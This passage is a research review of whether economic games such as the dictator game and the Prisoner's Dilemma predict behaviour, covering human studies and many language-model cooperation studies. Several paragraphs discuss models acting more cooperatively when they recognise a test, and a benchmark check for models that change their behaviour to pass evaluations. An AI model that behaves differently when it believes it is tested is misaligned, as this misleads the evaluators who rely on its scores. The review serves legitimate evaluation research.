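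Wang and Navarro-Martinez tested the effect of circumstances more directly. They started with an ordinary dictator game and changed it step by step to resemble a street collection for charity. A few days after playing, participants walked through a university square where an assistant asked them to donate. Some weeks later, an email invited them to look at volunteering opportunities. The table shows how strongly each version of the game correlated with these two behaviours.

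| Version of the game | Donation in the square | Interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Split €5 with another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Split €5 with a charity | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Same, but the player first earns the €5 | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Same, but an assistant with a bucket asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

About 100 people played each version, and the same people played the first two. Control groups who had played no game donated much like the players, so playing did not noticeably change behaviour in the square.

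All four versions have the same basic payoffs, since each euro given away is a euro less for the player. The large improvement in prediction came when players had to earn the money, a change that a payoff table would not show. By the last version, though, the game closely resembled the field situation, with an assistant holding a bucket and asking in nearly the same words for a donation to a similar charity. A correlation of 0.65 is useful for forecasting that behaviour, but we can learn little from it about generosity in general. None of the four versions significantly predicted interest in volunteering, and the two that best predicted donations were almost unrelated to it.

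The correlation between the two field behaviours was also close to zero (0.02 across 366 people). Levitt and List mention a similar result from 1928, when Hartshorne and May found that different people cheated in different situations.

These comparisons are hard to judge because a researcher can explain either result afterwards. If a game doesn't correlate with behaviour in a field setting, the researcher can say it was never meant to cover that setting, and if it does, they can usually point to some resemblance. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, therefore recorded which field settings researchers expect the games to match. They began with 52 papers from the leading economics journals, 34 of which linked their games to at least one field setting. They then used a language model to go through 433 papers from six other journals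 and found such links in 88%. They also surveyed 89 experimental and behavioural economists.

The expectations were broad. In the larger set, the papers that named any field setting named more than four on average, and 59% mentioned political and social issues. Some links were more specific. Among papers with such links, 35% of those using the ultimatum game mentioned negotiations and 4% mentioned charity, while 22% of those using the dictator game mentioned charity.

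These figures make some of the London results look less bad for the games, since few researchers would have expected a response to an ultimatum offer to predict a donation. But many would have expected the dictator game to predict one, and it failed to do so in London and reached only 0.21 in the square. The survey and the papers show what experts believe about the games, and nobody has yet tested most of those beliefs.

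### How much of the gap is noise

Some of the weakness may come from the measurements. Someone who gives nothing to a collector on Tuesday may be a generous person in a hurry. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from lasting differences between people, with chance accounting for the rest. Chance variation spreads out the scores on both measures but adds nothing to what they have in common, so it lowers the correlation between them:

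observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of game score × reliability of field measure)

If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 appears as 0.14. If both are 0.2, a true correlation of 0.70 also appears as 0.14. The average from the meta-analysis is therefore compatible with a weak or a strong relationship, depending on how noisy the measures were.

However, noise can't easily explain the results from the square. True correlations cannot exceed 1, so an observed correlation of 0.65 requires each measure to have a reliability of at least 0.65², or about 0.42. The donation was therefore a fairly reliable measure, at least of how people respond to a collector. If the ordinary dictator game had a reliability of 0.5, its true correlation with the donation was at most 0.21/√(0.5 × 0.42), or about 0.46. These figures are rough because they come from samples of 100,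 but they suggest that the ordinary game measured something substantially different from what the donation measured.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise. If one play of a game has reliability *r*, the average of *k* plays has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), provided the errors are independent. With *r* = 0.5, the average of seven plays has reliability 0.875. If one day of observing behaviour also has reliability 0.5, the average of fourteen days has reliability of about 0.93. A true correlation of 0.28 between game play and behaviour would then appear as about 0.25. More repetitions would bring it closer to 0.28 but not above it.

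In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Navarro-Martínez and Wang had people play three games on seven occasions and tracked their helpful acts for 14 days by asking them to reconstruct their day. The games correlated weakly with single acts. The correlation rose substantially as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds, and rose again when they used statistical methods that allow for measurement error. Navarro-Martínez and Wang conclude that the games capture underlying dispositions.

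This is the best evidence that the games predict behaviour elsewhere, but it relies partly on self-reports. Someone who likes to look generous may give more in an experiment and also remember more good deeds, which would raise the correlation. The score also predicts a combination of acts rather than any single one, so a game might predict fairly well how helpful someone is over two weeks but be of little use for predicting whether they will return a particular favour.

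### What carries over to AI models

AI models are easier to test than people in some ways. A tester can examine the exact model that a company will use, whereas people who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who don't. The tester can also run the same game with a model hundreds of times, at little cost and without the model remembering earlier plays, so the score for a given prompt can have a reliability close to 1. But the measure of behaviour elsewhere may still be noisy. If its reliability is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.28 appears as about 0.20, and repeating long simulations to reduce this noise costs more than repeating games.

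The number of models is a harder limit to overcome, because running each model more times does not add independent subjects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14, a researcher needs about 400 independent subjects. Even a study of 41 models, which is large for this kind of work, would need an observed correlation of about 0.31 to reach significance at the 5% level. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 41 models may provide less evidence than 41 unrelated people would.

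Levitt and List's equation applies only partly to AI models. A model can't spend the points in a prompt, so W, the utility from wealth, has no obvious equivalent unless training or instructions have made the model pursue points. Scrutiny may have an equivalent, since a payoff table strongly suggests that the situation is a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test would then seem more cooperative in games than it is in ordinary use.

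The wording of a game can also change how players behave. Experiments that changed only a game's name have shown this in people, and a model may also react to details that most people would ignore, such as the labels on the options. A person remembers a game they have just played, so an experimenter can't give them fifty fresh versions to find out how much each phrase matters, but a tester can do this with a model. A thousand runs of one prompt give a precise score for that prompt, but they don't show how much the score would change with a different one. To estimate a general disposition, the tester has to average over many wordings as well as many runs.

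## What language models do in standard games, and whether the games agree

In early tests, language models looked more cooperative than people. In 2023, Brookins and DeBacker had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists theirs among 15 studies that compared models with human players.

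Models appeared less generous in games with several rounds, tested the same year. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-by-two game for ten rounds each. The prompts gave only the payoffs and used neutral labels, F and J, for the options. A model's score was the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had played in its favour.

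The models scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, mostly because GPT-4 was good at defecting. When a scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the currency made no difference. When told the partner's whole plan in advance, GPT-4 also defected in every round, which is the most profitable reply. But when told that the partner sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three.

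The models did worse in games like Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict the moves of a partner who took turns, but it used its predictions only when the prompt asked for them before each move. A model can therefore score low on coordination because it doesn't use a skill it has.

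### Defection in a single round

By April 2026 the early result had reversed. *CoopEval* tested six models in four single-round dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty, so each wants to undercut the other by a dollar. Five of the six models defected in all four games, usually 100% of the time. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated about 20% of the time in the public goods game and about half the time in the other three.

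*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma test in August with GPT-4o and eight newer models. Again, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

*CoopEval* found cases in which GPT-4o recognised that one action was dominant but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". A cooperation rate near 50% may therefore reflect random choice rather than generosity. The newer models may also be better at following *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise their own points. So lower cooperation in newer models may not mean that models have become more selfish.

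### What restored cooperation

*CoopEval* then added four arrangements that can make cooperation profitable. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

- **Repetition.** The same players continue with an 80% chance of another round. With these payoffs, the threshold for cooperating with a Grim player is again 50%.
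- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see what the new partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps a player tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.
- **Mediation.** Players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player refuses, the mediator defects, which is the best reply anyway.
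- **Contracts.** Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does.

The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the gap between universal defection and universal cooperation they closed, averaged over the four games.

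| Arrangement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% |
| Repetition | 59% |
| Mediation | 70% |
| Contracts | 80% |

In theory, every one of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation between selfish players, so the differences come from how the models handled them. They handled reputation worst, cooperating less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Under reputation, they also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what a selfish player should do. Under repetition, the chance of another round made no difference. The three chances tested, 70%, 80% and 90%, are all above the threshold, but people did respond to this chance in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled.

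Single-round scores poorly predict how these models behave once they can make binding agreements. In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, so the same motive could produce near-total defection without contracts and widespread cooperation when contracts were available.

Kundu and colleagues found that telling a model how similar its partner is to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, can also change its behaviour in a single round. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will choose would play roughly this way. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason about the partner as a separate decision-maker, as a causal reasoner would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time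 at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

Some models cooperate more when told that their partner is similar to them, which could inflate their scores in self-play if they are told that the partner is a copy. Gemini and Claude models responded to similarity scores even when the scores were random noise.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions, at a cost of $1,950. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models were told this.

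The measures were simple:

- The cooperation rate is an average over ten games.
- The coordination rate is the share of rounds in which the two players' choices matched, across six games.
- The competition measures come mainly from bids in auctions.
- Strategic depth comes partly from a guessing game in which players name a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 says 33, and one who expects others to say 33 says 22. Affonso converts each guess into a number of such steps.

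Cooperation rates varied much more between models than the other measures did, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and the competitiveness index from 0.28 to 0.38.

That ratio depends heavily on one model. Without GPT-5 Nano, the lowest rate is 6.3% and the ratio falls to 11. The standard deviation divided by the mean is a steadier measure of disagreement. It is about 0.5 for the 25 cooperation rates and 0.06 for coordination, so the contrast remains but is smaller. Part of the contrast comes from how Affonso measured coordination. Two players who choose at random between two options match half the time, which leaves less room for models to differ. In matching pennies, one of the six coordination games, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they don't, so skilled play also produces matches half the time.

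The models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The nine frontier models played only scripted strategies, with one trial each. This matters because many models mostly return what they get. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. For the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, and Haiku's in only 50%. With partners like Haiku's, Opus's habits would produce a rate after the opening round of about

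0.928 × 0.5 + 0.045 × 0.5 ≈ 0.49,

compared with the 0.68 it actually had. Haiku's own figure is 0.37, so a gap of 31 percentage points shrinks to about 12. The correction may go too far, because some scripted partners repay cooperation and Opus earned part of theirs. Still, Affonso attributes the gap between the cheaper and frontier Claude models to training and capability, and the choice of opponents could explain much of it. It can't explain GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its partner had just cooperated.

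Affonso finds that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning does. But testing one of a developer's models is a poor way to predict how the next will behave. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

These rates seem to conflict with the near-total defection in *CoopEval*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected there, as did the other recent models, but in Affonso's repeated games it cooperated in every opening round and in 69% of rounds overall. Repetition can explain only part of the difference, because Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated 32% of the time in the known last round, when a selfish player would defect. Earlier cooperation may have carried over, or the model may behave differently when it isn't told to maximise its own points.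 Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

Affonso planned versions with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts but did not run them at scale. The frontier models also did not play each other. Whether the differences between models carry over to negotiation in ordinary language or to dealings with real money at stake remains untested.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

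In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, cooperate less than other models. They had seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent chose between two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6. In one of the groups, members could also pay to reward or punish each other. The prompts did not give the agents a goal.

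Four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini, o1-preview and o3-mini, contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. In their written explanations, agents in failing groups tended to justify their choices by their own gain.

However, one of these models, o3-mini, allows a more direct comparison because OpenAI lets users set how long it reasons. Its average contribution rose with that setting, from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning itself made models selfish, contributions should have fallen. But at high effort almost 30% of contributions were still 5 tokens or less, and the agents earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if they had all free-ridden. Their earnings were probably low largely because they punished each other, which takes one token from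 the punisher and three from the target each time.

Later studies also found no consistent effect.

| Study | Games | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | Four single-round dilemmas | Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, plus other models | Both versions defected |
| Affonso | Ten cooperation games | Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning | 39.3% and 39.8% |
| Affonso | Same | Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning | 26.5% and 28.5% |
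| Affonso | Same | DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) and V3 (ordinary) | 36.6% and 31.0% |

The two pairs of Claude and Gemini models in Affonso's data are the best evidence because each compares the same model with and without reasoning, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The result from *CoopEval* is less informative because reasoning can't reduce cooperation in a model that always defects without it. *CoopEval* suggests that developers may now train their ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, which would blur the distinction between the two.

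Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, found a difference in the other direction. In single rounds with no information about the partner's reputation, three small reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and two small ordinary models 20%. The models came from different developers, so reasoning may not be the cause. In 30-round games, the models played scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate. On average, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with the generous partners than with the extortionate ones, while the ordinary models cooperated almost equally with both.

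The reasoning models still defected in many rounds where cooperating would have earned them more, and their written reasoning shows why. Qwen3-8B repeatedly calculated the expected payoff for the current round alone, the same calculation that makes defection dominant in a one-shot game. Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, but the same sentence did not help an ordinary model.

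A plausible reading is that reasoning makes a model's choices depend more closely on how it interprets the task. If it treats the task as maximizing one round's payoff, it defects. If it treats the task as maximizing the total over many rounds, it cooperates with partners who also cooperate. Consistent with this, Kundu and colleagues report that with more reasoning effort, models' responses to similarity followed a formal model of this payoff calculation more closely. This reading would explain why studies with different games and prompts disagree about the average effect of reasoning. It would also mean that testers can't predict whether a reasoning model will cooperate without knowing how it will interpret its task.

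### Whether a cooperative model is cooperative in every game

Convergent validity requires that models rank similarly on cooperation in different games. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) ran a related test in which eight models played 928 matches across five games, each for two to five players. The games included sharing a fishery, forming coalitions and fighting to be the last survivor. In each round, the agents exchanged messages, predicted each other's moves and then acted.

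Shoresh and colleagues gave each model a single rating, as in chess, and checked how well the ratings predicted which of two models would earn more. The ratings scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adjusting them separately for each game raised the score only to 0.69. The rankings in individual games also agreed fairly well with the overall ranking. The average Kendall correlation was 0.68, which means that the two rankings put about 84% of pairs of models in the same order. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because the overall ranking includes the game it is compared with.

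A common ability therefore seems to help models in all five games, but only modestly, since the lowest-rated model still beat the highest-rated one about a quarter of the time. This is the ability to earn points, which is different from cooperativeness. In the survival game, a model can do well by betraying an ally at the right moment, so it could get the same rating as a trustworthy model.

Shoresh and colleagues also measured how the models played, including how accurately they predicted others, how much their messages influenced others, and how assertive they were, meaning how much their moves harmed other players. These measures form a profile for each model in each game. The same model's profiles in different games had an average correlation of 0.27, while different models' profiles in the same game had an average correlation of −0.05. So models have a recognisable style, but their style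 in one game only weakly predicts their style in another. Assertiveness, the measure closest to uncooperativeness, helped models win in some games and hurt them in others.

The evidence on whether cooperation in one game predicts behavior in others is mixed. In Affonso's data, models that cooperate more usually send more in trust games. GPT-5 Nano is lowest on both measures, and the frontier Claude models are high on both. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B is an exception. It cooperated only 19.9% of the time, but its trust score of 0.59 was above the average for Anthropic's models. Models with high cooperation rates also did not ask for a smaller share in bargaining games. When Affonso looked for common dimensions across many measures from the separate games, the strongest accounted for 25% of the variation and the next for 10%, so the measures are far from forming a single scale.

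Models can behave differently from one game to another even when the arrangement around the game stays the same. In *CoopEval*, the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its authors suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training text. In the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, even when they would probably meet the same partners again. A tester who had used only the Prisoner's Dilemma would have expected more cooperation in those games. These games also share much of their format, so their results could well agree less with results from less structured tasks.

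### Equal rates and different rules

Two players can cooperate equally often for different reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had played a repeated dilemma on a network. Each player chose one action for all its neighbours and saw their choices from the previous round. Mutual cooperation paid 7 per neighbour, defecting on a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid nothing. Players therefore had the motive to defect that Leibo and colleagues call greed, which is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, but not the one they call fear, because cooperating with a defector paid no less than defecting.

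Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on a grid of 625 players and found very different levels of cooperation. They then looked more closely at Meta's Llama 4, whose average came closest to the human data. Like people, groups of Llama 4 agents cooperated less after the early rounds and then levelled off. They cooperated 29% of the time on the grid, compared with 37% for people. Because the researchers chose Llama 4 for its fit on this grid, the resemblance is weaker evidence than a match on a network they had not used to choose the model. On a second, irregular network, Llama 4 agents cooperated 31% of the time and people 41%.

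Individual agents resembled individual people less closely. Individual cooperation rates on the grid had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. The rules they followed also differed. For players who had just cooperated, the researchers plotted the chance of cooperating again against the share of neighbours who had cooperated. The model's curve differed from the human one by about 40 percentage points on average. Among players who had just defected, the model responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought the spread of individual rates on the grid closer to the human one, but the rules still differed greatly.

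The same thing happens between models. The four models below come from Affonso's group of sixteen, so they played the same kinds of opponents.

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |

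The overall cooperation rates of Ministral 14B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are within three percentage points of each other. But if these patterns hold, Ministral would cooperate with a partner who always defects in about one round in four, and Haiku in about one in 27. Ministral would be easier to exploit, while Haiku would be a better partner for an agent that reliably cooperates.

An overall cooperation rate can also hide how a model behaves in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 69% and 71% of rounds against the same scripted strategies, but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 59%. Gemini 3 Pro went from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth. These figures come from fewer than a hundred games per model, but a drop from 54% to zero is too large to be chance. The last-round rate is more useful than the ten-round average for judging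 whether an agent would honour the final delivery under a contract.

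## Whether a score survives new wording, new payoffs and a check of the data

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American college students play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then ran a second experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors. They told some players that it was called the Community Game and others that it was called the Wall Street Game. The payoffs were the same, but people cooperated far more in the Community Game. Mitchell Hamline's *Aaron Wall Street Game Teaching Note* (2024) turns this result into a classroom exercise. The experimenters also collected predictions based on the players' reputations. The predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the people who made them greatly underestimated the name's effect.

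If a cooperation rate measures a model's disposition, it should stay roughly the same when a tester changes something irrelevant to cooperation, such as the order in which the two options are listed. If the rate changes with the order, it partly measures the layout of the prompt. It isn't always obvious which changes are irrelevant. A player can use the name "Community Game" to help predict what the others will do, so responding to the name isn't a mistake, and a score that changes with it may still be accurate for one kind of situation.

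### Adding payoffs to a realistic story

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the 1,535 scenarios in *GT-HARMBENCH* from a catalogue of AI risks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched each risk to one or more simple games, wrote the scenarios and removed those it rated unrealistic or badly structured. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. The four possible outcomes are described in words and together form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

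The researchers gave 14 models the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories both in words only and with numerical payoffs added. Adding the numbers raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and cut the rate of socially best choices by 10.6 points. The researchers also removed the stories from 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, leaving only the payoffs. Models then defected, which is the equilibrium choice, 91.2% of the time on average. In the original stories, both copies of a model had cooperated in 47% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

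Showing the payoffs made these models less cooperative, which is a direct problem for using matrix games as proxies. A tester has to show the payoffs in a matrix game, but an open-ended setting has none to show. The tester could correct for this if every model shifted by the same amount, but the shifts varied. The share of socially best choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. It hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and two others, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast.

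Bare games can also hide differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B all defected almost every time in *CoopEval*'s single-round games, so a tester with only those scores would have considered them equally uncooperative. In the stories, both copies cooperated in 75% of Prisoner's Dilemmas for Sonnet 4.5, 59% for GPT-5.2, 18% for Gemini 3 Flash and 13% for Qwen3-30B. Payoff numbers are not the only reason for the contrast, since *CoopEval* also told the models to maximise their own points.

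Most of the stories involve something terrible, such as an arms race or election manipulation. A model might accept limits on autonomous weapons because it disapproves of them, yet negotiate ruthlessly over something harmless, such as office space. Cobben and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of four models and found more talk of collective welfare and AI safety where the outcome was good, and more talk of maximising payoffs where it was bad. This pattern could appear whether the models are cooperative in general or only disapprove of the subject. The stories also end in a choice between two labelled options, so they only partly resemble an open-ended setting.

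The numbers may also affect play because a payoff table looks like a test. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 read the reasoning of ten models and flag cases where a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. It flagged 0.34% of cases on average, and no more than 2% for any model. This is reassuring, but the check catches only suspicions that a model writes down. It also can't show how the models would have played if they had been sure the situation was real. To find that out, a tester would have to present the same deal once as an exercise and once as a live transaction.

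Wording also affects which remedies seem to work. Contracts did best in *CoopEval*, but in GT-HARMBENCH, text describing a binding contract raised the share of socially best outcomes by only 3 points, while text describing a trusted mediator raised it by 31. In Chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash if neither side swerves, the contract text increased crashes from 6% to 38%. Models often went straight when told the other side would swerve. *CoopEval*'s contracts attach payments to moves, while GT-HARMBENCH's fix the moves themselves, so a finding that "contracts make models cooperate" would need to specify which kind.

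### New stories and new layouts

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, compared two settings for the same games: a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends who want a compromise. They ran no models and instead read the cooperation rates off charts published by Lorè and Heydari, who had tested three older models with 300 runs for each combination of model, game and setting. The table shows two of the four games. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does.

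| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, business | Prisoner's Dilemma, friends | Prisoner's Delight, business | Prisoner's Delight, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 19% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 86% | 100% |

The friendly story raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points across all four games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 31 because they shrank every effect by 30% to be cautious. They also give each model a robustness score, which is 1 if the model behaves identically in both stories. The average score was 0.78 after the same adjustment.

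GPT-3.5 had the highest robustness score, at 0.97, but it cooperated in fewer than half of its Prisoner's Delight games, where players have no reason to defect. Part of its stability probably came from its choices depending little on the payoffs. GPT-4's behaviour looks more sensible, since many people would treat a friend differently from a rival executive, but its cooperation rate in a Prisoner's Dilemma could be 0% or 99% depending on the story.

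In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested changes that should matter much less. They ran a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each prompt described the agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. Only the layout of this description varied, between a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph.

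The results against a scripted partner that always cooperates are just as stark. If an agent cooperates in a share *c* of rounds with this partner, its average payoff is

3*c* + 5(1 − *c*) = 5 − 2*c*,

so the payoff can vary by at most 2 points a round. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more with the table than with the paragraph. In other words, it cooperated in practically every round with one layout and in practically none with the other. With the bulleted list it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means that it cooperated in about 73% of rounds.

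The effect of the persona's layout varied widely among the other models. The largest gap between layouts was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, but changing how the prompt displayed the history of play mostly moved it by less than 10 points. It would have been hard to guess in advance that the layout of the persona matters more than the layout of the history.

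Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested many such changes on twelve small open-weight models. Changes to what the agents knew or had to do, such as a new persona or an instruction to reason step by step, significantly shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those shifts were large. Swapping the order of the two actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Akata and colleagues had found that reordering the options did not change how GPT-4 played after a defection, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model.

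In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found that three open-weight models playing two-by-two games were biased toward certain option letters. They also trained simple classifiers to identify each model's inferences about its opponent from its internal activations. The models often failed to choose the action with the highest payoff given those inferences, and acting on them would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. A model may therefore defect because it fails to act on what it has inferred, so a defection may be weak evidence about its goals.

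A story can also override a disposition the tester has assigned. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a theft in a mansion, all with the same stages, limits and types of action. They gave three models ten different personas. For reading, talking and running tests, the three ways of gathering information, the story explained 5 to 31 times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. Models read documents when fixing computers and talked to people when investigating a disease, even though talking was associated with failure in the disease game.

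Wang and her co-authors then trained a classifier to recognise the personas from behaviour in one story and applied it to another. It was right 10.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The personas that did carry over tended to name an action directly, such as preferring to learn through conversation. When the researchers removed the words naming the action from one such persona, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. These games have only one agent, so they don't directly measure cooperation. But even dispositions written into the prompt mostly failed to carry over between tasks with the same structure, whereas a tester who uses a matrix game hopes that a disposition not written into the prompt will carry over to tasks with a different structure.

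Richer simulations are also sensitive to how they are set up. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents and found that showing each agent ten posts instead of five made agents with the same opinions interact more with each other. Changing how much the agents remembered had no significant effect. The researchers argue that open-ended simulations need more auditing than games because their designers make more choices with less theory to guide them.

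### Multiplying every payoff

With a change of story, it is debatable how much a model's behaviour should change. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number is a cleaner test because standard theory gives an exact answer: behaviour should not change at all. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and multiply them by *k*. Defecting still earns more than cooperating against either move. The threshold for cooperating with a Grim player, who defects forever after one defection, becomes

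δ ≥ (5*k* − 3*k*)/(5*k* − 1*k*) = 0.5,

because *k* cancels. Every other comparison between expected payoffs also keeps its direction. The multiplied game is the same game in different units, like a price in cents instead of dollars.

The result applies to utilities, which include everything the player cares about. A person may reasonably play differently for $5,000 than for $5, because each extra dollar may matter less or because cheating someone out of $5,000 feels worse. Points in a prompt have no such consequences. But the story and the persona stay the same when the points increase, so a model that weighed them against the points could change its behaviour without contradicting the theory.

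In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by ten numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. The prompt presented the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation. Copies of the same model played each other in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish. The published data cover 12,000 pairs of agents, and the main results use 10,000 of them, from five models.

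| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five ranges were larger than chance would produce. The scale also changes which model looks more cooperative. At one scale Grok cooperated less than Claude did at any scale, and at another it cooperated twice as much as Claude did at its most cooperative. Most of the change in cooperation was at multipliers of 1 or below, where many of the payoffs are fractions. From 1 upwards, the models had no common pattern.

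Averaging over models hides much of this. The pooled cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points, less than the range for three of the five models, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so. Four of the five models were most sensitive to scale in English. However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties and then asked the agent to maximise its reward. This inconsistency may partly explain the differences between languages.

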